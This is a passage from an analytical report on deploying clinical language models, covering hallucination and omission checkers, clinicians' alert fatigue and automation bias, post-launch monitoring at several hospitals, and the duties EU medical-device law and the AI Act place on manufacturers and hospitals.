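GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also make the same mistakes. If GPT-5 labels a false sentence as correct and GPT-5-mini gives it a high support score, CARE neither flags the sentence nor counts it as a miss. In a deliberately pessimistic simulation of such shared errors, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27.1%. Using clinicians' labels instead would remove the dependence on GPT-5, so a hospital that can afford to have 50 to 100 documents labelled by hand should probably do so.

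### How clinicians treat the alerts they already get

A correct flag helps only if someone acts on it, and hospitals have long had computer warnings that clinicians dismiss. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites figures from a large academic health system where pop-up alerts about inpatients fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. That is too short to compare a note with a transcript. The same paper cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

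Clinicians who see many false alarms can start to override alerts out of habit and then overlook the correct ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient encounter generated more of them.

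But clinicians who override an alert may still act on the problem it raises. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The most common reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again, followed by plans to review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses, though the clinicians may not always have followed through. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also track response times, the reasons for overrides and what happened to patients afterwards.

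Some alerts fail because they appear at the wrong moment. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Similarly, an omission checker that ran before the clinician had finished the note could flag facts they were about to add.

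The override rates for pop-ups may not apply to flags on a draft. A pop-up interrupts other work, whereas a clinician editing a note is already looking for mistakes. A highlighted sentence is also easy to check. In the CARE study, the clinicians independently highlighted about half of the sentences that CARE flagged as omissions, even though most of the flags were wrong according to GPT-5's labels. But each clinician was reviewing 25 documents for research, and a doctor with a full clinic might soon pay less attention.

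### When no flag appears

*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for clinicians' tendency to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. It argues that the more clinicians trust a system, the more this absence reassures them. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain passages, similarly warns that readers of partly highlighted text may assume someone has checked the rest. The danger is greatest with hallucinations that the model repeats consistently, because these are not highlighted.

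Neither study measured how often this happens. A note that passes a useful check is less likely to be faulty, so some reassurance is reasonable. Too much would be a mistake, because each check missed most of the omissions in the example of 1,000 notes.

As a rough calculation, suppose clinicians working without a checker catch 30% of omissions, about the rate among the physicians who edited AI-drafted patient messages. They would find 46 of the 154. Suppose also that clinicians with a checker act on every correct flag.

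| Checker | Omissions found if clinicians read unflagged notes as before | Omissions found if clinicians stop checking unflagged notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | Not applicable |
| Single long prompt | 86 | 57 |
| Pipeline | 73 | 38 |

If clinicians relied completely on the pipeline, they would find fewer omissions than with no checker. With the single prompt they would still find more, but if they also dismissed half of its correct flags, the total found would fall to about 28. Clinicians who relied on either checker would probably also miss more invented content, because neither checker's omission result shows that the rest of the note is accurate.

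The CARE study offers a little direct evidence that flags don't make clinicians careless about the rest of the summary. Clinicians corrected 58% of the unflagged hallucinations in reviews with flags, compared with 47% of all hallucinations in reviews without them. But these clinicians were three co-authors who knew that the system missed errors, so they don't represent ordinary users well.

In experiments with medical images, wrong computer readings have strongly influenced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell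 from 82.3% to 45.5%. A wrong suggestion influences people more than a missing flag does, so these figures can't be applied directly to unflagged text, but they suggest that experience offers only partial protection.

False flags can mislead people as well as waste their time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers called the same share unremarkable with and without AI. Someone reviewing a clinical note could similarly delete a true sentence because a checker had flagged it, and junior doctors may be more likely to do so.

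People don't always defer to a computer, however. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. If the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when it had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because its threshold produced too many false alarms and sceptical readers corrected only some of them.

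A flag's design may affect how carefully people check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, which favours flags that name the missing fact and show the relevant passage over flags that give only a score. Adding a confidence score may not help much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Users still couldn't tell which answers with similar scores were wrong.

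A hospital can test for false reassurance before it turns the flags on for everyone. It could plant errors in practice drafts, including some that the checker misses. Half of the clinicians would review the drafts with flags and half without. If those who saw flags corrected fewer of the errors the checker missed, the hospital would know that the checker was making them less careful, and could weigh that loss against the errors the flags helped them find.

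## Watching a deployed system over time

A hospital that tests a tool and its checker before launch learns how well they work at that time. The model, the patients and the tool's uses can all change afterwards, and a checker that reads one note at a time can't detect a trend.

### What changes after launch

A model can change without the hospital doing anything, as Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, pointed out in a talk a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini update and retire models on their own schedule. Kellogg and colleagues note that a hospital may not always know when a vendor has changed a model.

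Quality can also decline while the model stays the same. A traditional prediction model, such as one for sepsis, learns from one population of patients and gets worse as that population changes. Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals can't assume the same of language models, which weren't trained for a particular clinical task or population. But a language model's knowledge does go out of date, so it may keep giving the old advice after a guideline changes, and an LLM judge that learned the same advice will probably approve it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes of decline outside the model, including new devices, new coding systems and changes in the data that other systems supply.

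Clinicians also find new uses for a tool. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people may write their own prompts for private use and never tell the hospital, so nobody monitors the results.

Some failures affect only one department. Suppose a department writes 5% of a hospital's notes, and after a template change the share of its notes that are faulty rises from 10% to 40%. The rate for the whole hospital rises only from 10% to 11.5%. In a random sample of 200 notes, reviewers would find about 23 faulty ones instead of 20, which is well within chance variation. In a separate sample of 40 notes from that department, they would find about 16 instead of 4.

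Other failures affect one group of patients. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that reads up to 20 of the hospital's documents about a patient and stops at 50,000 characters. It is more likely to leave out something important when a patient has decades of notes.

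### Logging and sampling

Monitoring starts with a log. For each output, a hospital needs to record the input, the draft, the text the clinician signed, the checker's verdict, and the versions of the model and the prompt. Kellogg and colleagues recommend a standard format, such as the proposed MedLog protocol, so that hospitals can pool what they learn. If a version turns out to be faulty, the hospital can use the log to find every note produced with that version.

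Someone then has to read a random sample of the outputs. The sample should include extra notes from small departments, as well as notes that the checker passed. Finding rare failures takes a large sample. If a failure affects 1% of notes, reviewers have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a less demanding routine for clinicians who use ambient scribes. For about one note in 20, the clinician writes or dictates a short version before opening the AI draft, then compares the two. Writing first should help clinicians notice what the draft leaves out, since they aren't starting from its account of the visit. The paper also recommends routinely checking consultations where omissions matter most, such as first visits and conversations about a serious diagnosis. A hospital should keep those results separate from the random sample, because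 difficult consultations probably have more errors than average.

Kellogg and colleagues propose two tiers of review. LLM judges and other automatic measures screen outputs often and cheaply, and people review the flagged outputs. If people read only those, they will never see the errors that the automatic screening misses. The paper also calls for periodic human checks to "audit the auditor", which could find those errors if they included unflagged outputs.

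### Measures and triggers

Most of the measures a hospital can track cheaply are ambiguous:

| Measure | What a change might mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | Drafts have become better or worse | It also falls when clinicians read less carefully |
| Flag rate | Errors have become more or less common | The checker or the mix of patients may have changed |
| Ratings and complaints | Users have noticed a problem | People stop giving feedback |
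| Response time, length and cost | The vendor may have changed the model | They don't measure accuracy |
| Patient outcomes | The tool is affecting care | Many other things affect them, and they take time to appear |

Having clinicians independently review a sample of drafts is the best way to interpret the other measures. A falling edit rate probably means the drafts have improved if reviewers also find fewer errors, but if they find as many as before, clinicians may have stopped checking.

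The hospital also has to decide in advance how large a change calls for action. Kellogg and colleagues don't set this threshold but point to statistical quality control, the methods factories use to spot a faulty process. A common rule is to act when a result is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. If reviewers read 200 notes a month and usually find errors in 10% of them, the standard deviation of the monthly error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the hospital would act if the rate rose above 16.4%.

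A lasting rise to 14% would usually stay below that limit. A hospital can catch it with a second rule, which is to act when eight monthly results in a row are above the usual level. If nothing has changed, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 256. But eight months is a long time to leave a worse tool running, so a hospital that cares about changes of this size needs larger samples.

Serious errors shouldn't wait for a trend. One missed emergency is enough reason to investigate, even if the monthly figures look normal.

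### Pausing a tool

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that before hospitals introduce a tool, they should decide who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) divides this into three decisions: who can override the tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. Hospitals can run drills to test whether these arrangements work.

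Many problems can be fixed without pausing the tool. Kellogg and colleagues suggest trying a new prompt or correcting the retrieved documents before changing the model. If the problem is how people use the tool, training them or improving the interface may help more.

If an update caused the problem, the quickest fix is to return to the earlier version, but the vendor may have withdrawn it. The Brussels hospital has more control because it runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server. The server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for a smaller model would cost less than $50,000.

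When a tool is paused, clinicians have to take over its work, and they may be out of practice, so Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to require regular practice of important tasks without AI. They also recommend keeping example inputs for every workflow so staff can confirm that a repair works before they restart the tool. Someone should review the notes from the faulty period, because turning off a scribe doesn't remove its errors from patients' records.

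### Grouping tools by shared ability

A large health system may have hundreds of uses for language models, too many to monitor one by one. In November 2025 Kellogg and colleagues proposed capability-based monitoring, which groups tools that use the same model and rely on the same ability. Hospital-course summaries, ambient scribes' notes and discharge instructions for patients, for example, all depend on summarising. The other groups cover extracting information, classifying, answering questions, simplifying, translating, retrieving documents, and running safety checks such as hallucination detection.

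The paper's main argument is that tools with a shared ability probably share weaknesses. In its hypothetical hospital, three summarising tools each leave out information occasionally, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the reports, they find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so they add a step that shortens the input to all three tools.

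Combining results across tools also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose reviewers read 200 outputs a month from each of three tools and usually find an omission in 5% of them. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, the hospital would act at about 19 faulty outputs for one tool, or 46 for all three together.

| Faulty outputs in a month | Each tool | All three | Does the hospital act? |
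|---|---|---|---|
| Usual level | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | No |
| All three tools get slightly worse | 16, 16, 16 | 48 | Only on the combined count |
| One tool gets much worse | 25, 10, 10 | 45 | Only on that tool's own count |

Combined monitoring could therefore miss a serious failure in one tool. Hospitals should probably track both counts, which takes little extra work once reviewers have read the outputs. Kellogg and colleagues would keep individual monitoring for the riskiest uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician reviews.

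The proposal includes nine kinds of measures. Experts count factual errors in sampled outputs, and LLM judges can help assess accuracy, reasoning, style, offensive language and whether the model refuses unsafe requests. Software tracks how much clinicians edit the drafts, how often they accept them and whether results differ between specialties or groups of patients. It also tracks changes in the inputs and how much time and computing each query uses. A sudden shift in time or computing may be an early sign that the vendor has changed the model.

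The paper marks about 50 combinations of ability and measure as priorities. If a hospital monitored all of them and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it would investigate two or three false alarms a month. Many of the measures also still need human reviewers, because nobody has shown that an automatic version matches their judgments.

Tools in the same group can also fail for different reasons. An ambient scribe may mishear a word, while a discharge summary tool may draw on the wrong notes. Kellogg and colleagues accept that one repair won't always work for every tool, and advise hospitals to confirm that the model is at fault rather than the software around it. They support their approach with reasoning and hypothetical examples, but no trial comparing it with monitoring each task separately. Their argument about shared weaknesses is convincing for tools built on the same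 model, but less so for products from several vendors.

### Monitoring in practice

Keyes described how Stanford monitors ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record and runs automated tasks. More than 4,000 clinicians were using it. The team tracks whether ChatEHR finds its data and delivers its output, whether the output is accurate, and whether ChatEHR improves care.

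In one task, the model identifies patients who might benefit from seeing a specialist and cites evidence from the record for each recommendation. A clinician then decides whether to refer the patient. The patient record stores each decision, and the data science team investigates when clinicians start to disagree with the model more often. Recording these decisions should produce far more feedback than voluntary ratings, which Stanford's users rarely gave. But the disagreement rate, like the edit rate, will also fall if clinicians start to approve recommendations without thinking.

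When a new model comes out, the team tests it on cases that clinicians have already labelled. The team also runs automated reports that check outputs against the patient's notes claim by claim, as VeriFact does, and estimate a hallucination rate for each model. In the August report, the team recommended replacing GPT-4o mini, which had a much higher rate than the other two models.

Later user ratings of what appears to be the same tool were consistent with this finding. But they date from September 2025 onwards, so GPT-4o mini was apparently still answering questions after the team had recommended replacing it.

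The Brussels hospital relied more on voluntary feedback. It began with a one-month pilot in which 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months but gave less feedback than during the pilot. Griot and colleagues conclude that people report less once a tool becomes routine and that hospitals need automated monitoring as well.

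Feedback may have fallen partly because users had fewer conversations. Pilot users averaged 17 conversations in the month, compared with about three per user per month after the launch. People who join a pilot may also feel more obliged to comment. Whatever the reason, the hospital couldn't take the drop as a sign that the answers had improved.

MATRI, the maternal-health chatbot in India, has a weekly review that doesn't depend on users' complaints. According to Jha and colleagues, the reviewers first remove duplicates and set aside greetings and other messages without substance. They look for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations, calculation errors, slow replies and cases where the chatbot ignored something the user had already said. They then record recurring problems and recommend changes.

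The review is designed to find new kinds of failure, and its procedure changes as the team finds them. It therefore can't reliably show whether the chatbot is getting safer, because a rise in recorded problems could mean that reviewers have learned to look for more. The reviewers' risk labels also aren't clinicians' judgments. Having clinicians assess a small random sample every month by fixed criteria would show how safety changes over time.

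It is unclear how many hospitals do even this much. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The article doesn't name the review. It also claims that human oversight "vanishes" once software goes live, which goes further than the finding, because a study may not mention monitoring that a hospital does, especially if the study ended at launch. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments and none had formal oversight, the rate across all deployments could plausibly be as high as about 22%.

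Two other reviews make the general concern more credible. Evans (2026) examined frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision support and found none that included a recommendation to involve health professionals in monitoring after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched for peer-reviewed evidence on clinical AI after development and found 18 studies or reports, only some of which monitored a tool in live use. Most of the evidence from live use came from high-income settings, and much of it concerned radiology. Monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting the problems it found. The search excluded hospitals' internal reports, so it may have missed much routine monitoring.

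### Reports from many hospitals

Pooling reports from many hospitals can reveal a rare error that a single hospital might see once and dismiss as a fluke. ECRI (2026) announced in August that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors. The network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. It is free and confidential, and it accepts near misses as well as errors that reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard. These reports don't replace those required by law.

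By November ECRI had begun to receive AI reports. It had also won a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help develop a way to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals over time. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable and was still looking for hospitals to take part.

The reporting network can reveal new kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are. To estimate that, ECRI would need to know how often hospitals used each tool and what share of errors they reported. A product with many reports may be unsafe, or it may be popular with hospitals that report conscientiously. TechTarget (2026) cites ECRI's view that harm of all kinds goes unreported when reporting systems are too complicated or staff don't feel safe using them.

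People also can't report an error they haven't recognised. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate national rates, but the proportion who were unsure is worrying.

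### Re-testing the checker

The checker needs monitoring as well. If it uses an LLM judge, the vendor can update the judge's model, and someone at the hospital can change its prompt or threshold. When medical advice changes, a judge that relies on old knowledge could also reject correct advice from a new guideline. Similarly, an early version of MATRI's judge marked India-specific guidelines as wrong, which partly explains why it agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. Agreement improved substantially after Jha and colleagues gave it the retrieved guidelines and told it to check claims against them instead of its own knowledge.

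A hospital can keep a fixed set of notes with known errors and run the checker on it every week and after every planned change. If the results on these notes shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the checker has changed. If they stay the same while the flag rate on new notes rises, the notes or the patients have probably changed. The fixed set will resemble current notes less over time, so the hospital also has to test the checker on recent ones.

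The number of recent notes depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

Estimating a false-alarm rate near 5% to within two percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02², or about 457 clean notes. With only 100 clean notes, the margin would be about 4.3 points, so the hospital could hardly distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 9%.

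To find 457 clean notes, reviewers have to read more than 457, because they don't know in advance which ones are clean. Measuring a detection rate can take far more reading, because the hospital needs enough faulty notes. The table shows how many notes reviewers must read in total if 31.3% are faulty, as in the audit of three scribes, and if only 2% are.

| Rate to estimate | Notes needed | Notes to read if 31.3% are faulty | Notes to read if 2% are faulty |
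|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate near 5%, to within 2 points | 457 clean | About 665 | About 466 |
| Detection rate near 60%, to within 10 points | 93 faulty | About 300 | About 4,650 |

These totals apply to each group a hospital wants to assess separately. When Fox and colleagues tested one omission checker on real notes, its false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital with several scribes can't assume that one estimate applies to all of them.

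A hospital can track false alarms with less work if clinicians already review every flag and record whether it was correct. Suppose they reject 45 flags in a month with 1,000 notes. The hospital doesn't know exactly how many notes were clean, but if the number was between 850 and 950, the false-alarm rate was between 4.7% and 5.3%. The estimate will be too high if clinicians dismiss correct flags, so someone should recheck a few of the rejected ones.

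Clinicians' verdicts on flags don't give the detection rate, because they leave out the errors the checker missed. For rare errors, a hospital can plant mistakes in copies of recent notes and count how many the checker finds. But the omission checkers flagged a much larger share of faulty notes from real scribes than of notes with a planted omission, so planted errors are better for detecting changes in a checker than for estimating how many real errors it catches.

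## What European law requires of manufacturers and hospitals

Two EU laws apply to clinical language models. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, covers products with a medical purpose and places most of its duties on the manufacturer. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some fall on the manufacturer (the "provider" in the Act) and others on the hospital (the "deployer"). The MDR applies now, but the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices don't start until 2 August 2028.

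### When a clinical language model is a medical device

Under Article 2(1) of the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Under Article 2(12), that intention is determined by the label, the instructions and the advertising. A general chatbot therefore doesn't become a device just because a doctor asks it about a patient. But a company whose advertisements promise a diagnosis can't avoid the MDR by adding a disclaimer.

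Hugh Harvey, a co-author of the 2023 proposal for an oversight layer, and Mike Pogose worked through an imaginary product in Hardian Health's *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device*. Their "MedGPT" suggests the three likeliest diagnoses to doctors who see adult outpatients. It is a device, and they expected it to fall into class IIa, the second-lowest of the MDR's four risk classes. The class depends on what the output is for and how serious the risk to the patient is:

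| Purpose of the output | Non-serious risk | Serious risk | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating or diagnosing | IIa | IIb | III |
| Driving clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Informing clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in class IIa or higher before the manufacturer can sell them. Manufacturers of most class I devices can declare conformity themselves.

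Ambient scribes are harder to classify. A scribe that only turns a conversation into a note arguably has no medical purpose, but one designed to suggest diagnoses probably does. If a transcription tool writes "Peptic ulcer disease" when the doctor never said it, that is more likely to count as a fault than to make the tool a medical device, because the manufacturer didn't intend it. According to TU Dresden, Stephen Gilbert took a broader view in a 2023 article, arguing that almost every medical use of a language model requires regulatory control in the EU and the US.

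### What the manufacturer has to do

Article 10 of the MDR requires manufacturers to have a risk management system. They must update their estimates of each harm's likelihood and severity based on what they learn from actual use, including use outside the stated purpose.

Article 83 requires post-market surveillance, which means the manufacturer has to actively collect and analyse data on the device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Harvey and Pogose suggest further clinical studies or regular audits of sampled outputs, and warn manufacturers not to underestimate the work needed to "audit potentially billions of input/output pairs forever". Under Article 86, the manufacturer of a class IIa device has to update its safety report at least every two years.

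Article 87 of the MDR requires manufacturers to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if a patient died or deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include those that might have caused serious harm. If an AI scribe that counts as a medical device records an aspirin allergy that a heart attack patient doesn't have, the manufacturer may have to report the error even if a pharmacist catches it before the patient misses the drug. Under Article 88, manufacturers must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. The MDR leaves hospitals' reporting duties largely to national law.

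### Whether these duties suit a language model

Onitiu and colleagues argue that these duties are designed for tools with a fixed purpose, but a new prompt can change a tool's purpose. In their hypothetical example, a lung tool is meant for patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer, but a doctor might ask it to rule out a lung abscess, a task the manufacturer may never have tested.

A manufacturer that can't reliably estimate how likely a harm is may have to rank the risk by severity alone. If it assumes the worst case for every hallucination, the tool looks too dangerous to use, but if it ranks hallucinations as minor, it may accept errors that could kill someone.

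Onitiu and colleagues also object to how the MDR handles monitoring, citing Hill and colleagues, who argue that surveillance under the MDR concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths more than on whether a device keeps performing well. A language model's malfunctions are hard to tell from its normal operation, because a model that invents a symptom is producing likely words, just as it does when its output is correct.

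The opposing view is that the existing duties already cover this. The MDR's wording supports that view, since Article 83 names performance alongside safety, and Article 2(64) includes a deterioration in performance in its definition of an incident. If a scribe's share of faulty notes rose from 10% to 20%, its manufacturer could hardly argue that it had no duty to notice. Manufacturers can also partly manage the problem of changing uses. Harvey and Pogose's design includes fixed rules for refusing questions outside the product's purpose, such as those about obstetrics.

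The paper also overstates the risk that a deployed model could learn about new diseases or groups of patients from use. Most deployed models don't learn this way, because their parameters stay fixed until someone updates them. A new prompt can still get a fixed model to do something nobody tested.

The criticism is strongest for a product that is consistently mediocre. If a scribe leaves out something important in 15% of notes both at launch and two years later, there is no trend to report. Individual omissions reach the authorities only if someone notices them and considers them serious. The existing duties seem broad enough to require manufacturers to monitor performance over time, but they don't specify how much monitoring is required. One manufacturer could read 50 outputs a year and another 5,000, and both might claim to comply.

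Onitiu and colleagues intend "walking backward" to complement the current process. A manufacturer would have to specify which questions the model may answer, how users should phrase them and which remaining risks are tolerable for each task. Regulators could ask for much of this through guidance, without a new law.

### When the AI Act reaches medical devices

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment of the device. This rule would cover MedGPT but not a scribe that isn't a medical device.

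*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. The later date applies to medical devices because the MDR is one of the Annex I laws.

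Emergency triage may be an exception, because it is also on the Annex III list. For products in both groups, the Omnibus requires the assessment procedure in device law but does not specify which start date applies. A manufacturer of a triage chatbot would be safer preparing for December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market by the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor can keep selling new copies of the unchanged design. Replacing a scribe's language model would probably count as a significant change, though the Omnibus doesn't specify this. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

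Some lighter duties already apply. Article 4 requires manufacturers and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The European Commission may also reduce the high-risk duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where laws such as the MDR already give equal protection, and it can then limit the matching requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Hospitals' duties are in Article 26, so the Commission can't limit them this way.

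A separate proposal to revise the MDR could have a much larger effect. The Commission published it on 16 December 2025, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as the Omnibus did with machinery. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to Section B products, and Article 26 isn't one of them.

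The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. National ministers reached a political agreement on 8 December 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and until they do, a hospital can't be sure that Article 26 will ever apply directly to its medical devices.

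The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members carry out these checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them.

### The hospital's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a deployer has to do once the rules apply:

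- **Follow the instructions (26(1)).** If the manufacturer's instructions require a clinician to read every draft, the hospital can't file drafts automatically.
- **Assign human oversight (26(2)).** The people in charge need competence, training, authority and support.
- **Check the input data (26(4)).** Where the hospital controls the input, it has to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.
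- **Monitor operation (26(5)).** The hospital does this on the basis of the manufacturer's instructions and passes relevant information back.
- **Report risks and suspend use (26(5)).** If the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital has to inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using it.
- **Report serious incidents (26(5)).** The hospital has to tell the manufacturer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
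- **Keep logs (26(6)).** The hospital has to keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The oversight duty is the most open to interpretation. A hospital might name the clinician who signs each note as the overseer, but physicians in the patient-message experiment missed most of the faulty drafts even though they were competent and free to change them. The "support" that Article 26 requires could reasonably include enough time to check or a tool that points to likely errors, but the article sets no minimum.

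Article 26 does not require a hospital to suspend a system over every wrong note, because "risk" in EU product law means danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The hospital has to decide how many errors are too many, since the article gives no figure. Choosing a threshold in advance, such as the three-standard-deviation rule, would at least help the hospital explain its decision.

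The logging duty is narrower than good monitoring requires. It covers logs the tool generates automatically, which may not include the text a clinician finally signed. Logs held only on the vendor's servers may also be outside the hospital's control. A hospital that wants to trace every note written by a faulty version of the tool should secure access to the logs in its contract.

Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Patients have no matching right under Article 26 for most medical devices, because the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

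### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data, some of it reported by hospitals, on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The provider must base this work on a written plan and include it in the product's technical documentation. A company that already has a surveillance system under the MDR can build these requirements into it.

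The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so this duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a device as high-risk, so Article 72 probably has no practical effect for medical devices until August 2028.

The Commission was supposed to impose a standard template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give companies more flexibility. As a result, hospitals may find it harder to compare vendors' plans.

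### Whether the law requires real-time checking

Neither the MDR nor the AI Act requires software to check each output as a clinical language model produces it. Article 14 of the AI Act does require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

In its introduction, the Omnibus lists prompt guardrails and output controls among the measures that could stop AI systems from producing sexual images of people without their consent. It doesn't mention comparable runtime safeguards for clinical text.

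A manufacturer might still have to add a checker under the MDR's general rules. Annex I requires manufacturers to control risks in a set order, first by making the design as safe as possible, then by adding protective measures where appropriate, including alarms, and then by providing warnings and training. A checker is a protective measure, so a manufacturer that relies only on a warning in the manual to read every note carefully should be able to explain why a checker wouldn't help.

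At present, a manufacturer could defend not using an automated checker by pointing to the many omissions that checkers miss and the false alarms they raise. That defence will weaken as checkers improve, because the MDR requires manufacturers to take account of the state of the art.

Article 26(1) will also require hospitals to run the manufacturer's checker on every draft if the manufacturer includes this in its instructions.

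### Whether an oversight layer is itself a device

The answer depends on who supplies the checker and what it is for. The likely outcomes are:

| Oversight layer | Under the MDR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer builds it into a medical device | Part of that device | Part of a high-risk system if a notified body has to assess the device |
| Another company sells it for use with a particular medical device | Probably an accessory, which has to meet device rules, or a device itself | High-risk if a notified body has to assess it |
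| A company sells it to assess advice about individual patients | Probably a device | High-risk if a notified body has to assess it |
| It compares a transcription tool's notes with the transcript | Probably not a device | Probably not high-risk |

Harvey and Pogose's design belongs in the top row. A module compares MedGPT's answers with a curated medical database and sends doubtful ones back for revision. The manufacturer has to document and test the whole system, including the database, which Harvey and Pogose consider a major obstacle because medical guidelines change and differ between countries.

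The EU's Omnibus also amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Article 3(14) now covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A checker meant to catch wrong doses fits this definition well. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for matters unrelated to safety, including some kinds of quality control, so a checker that only corrects formatting would fall outside the definition.

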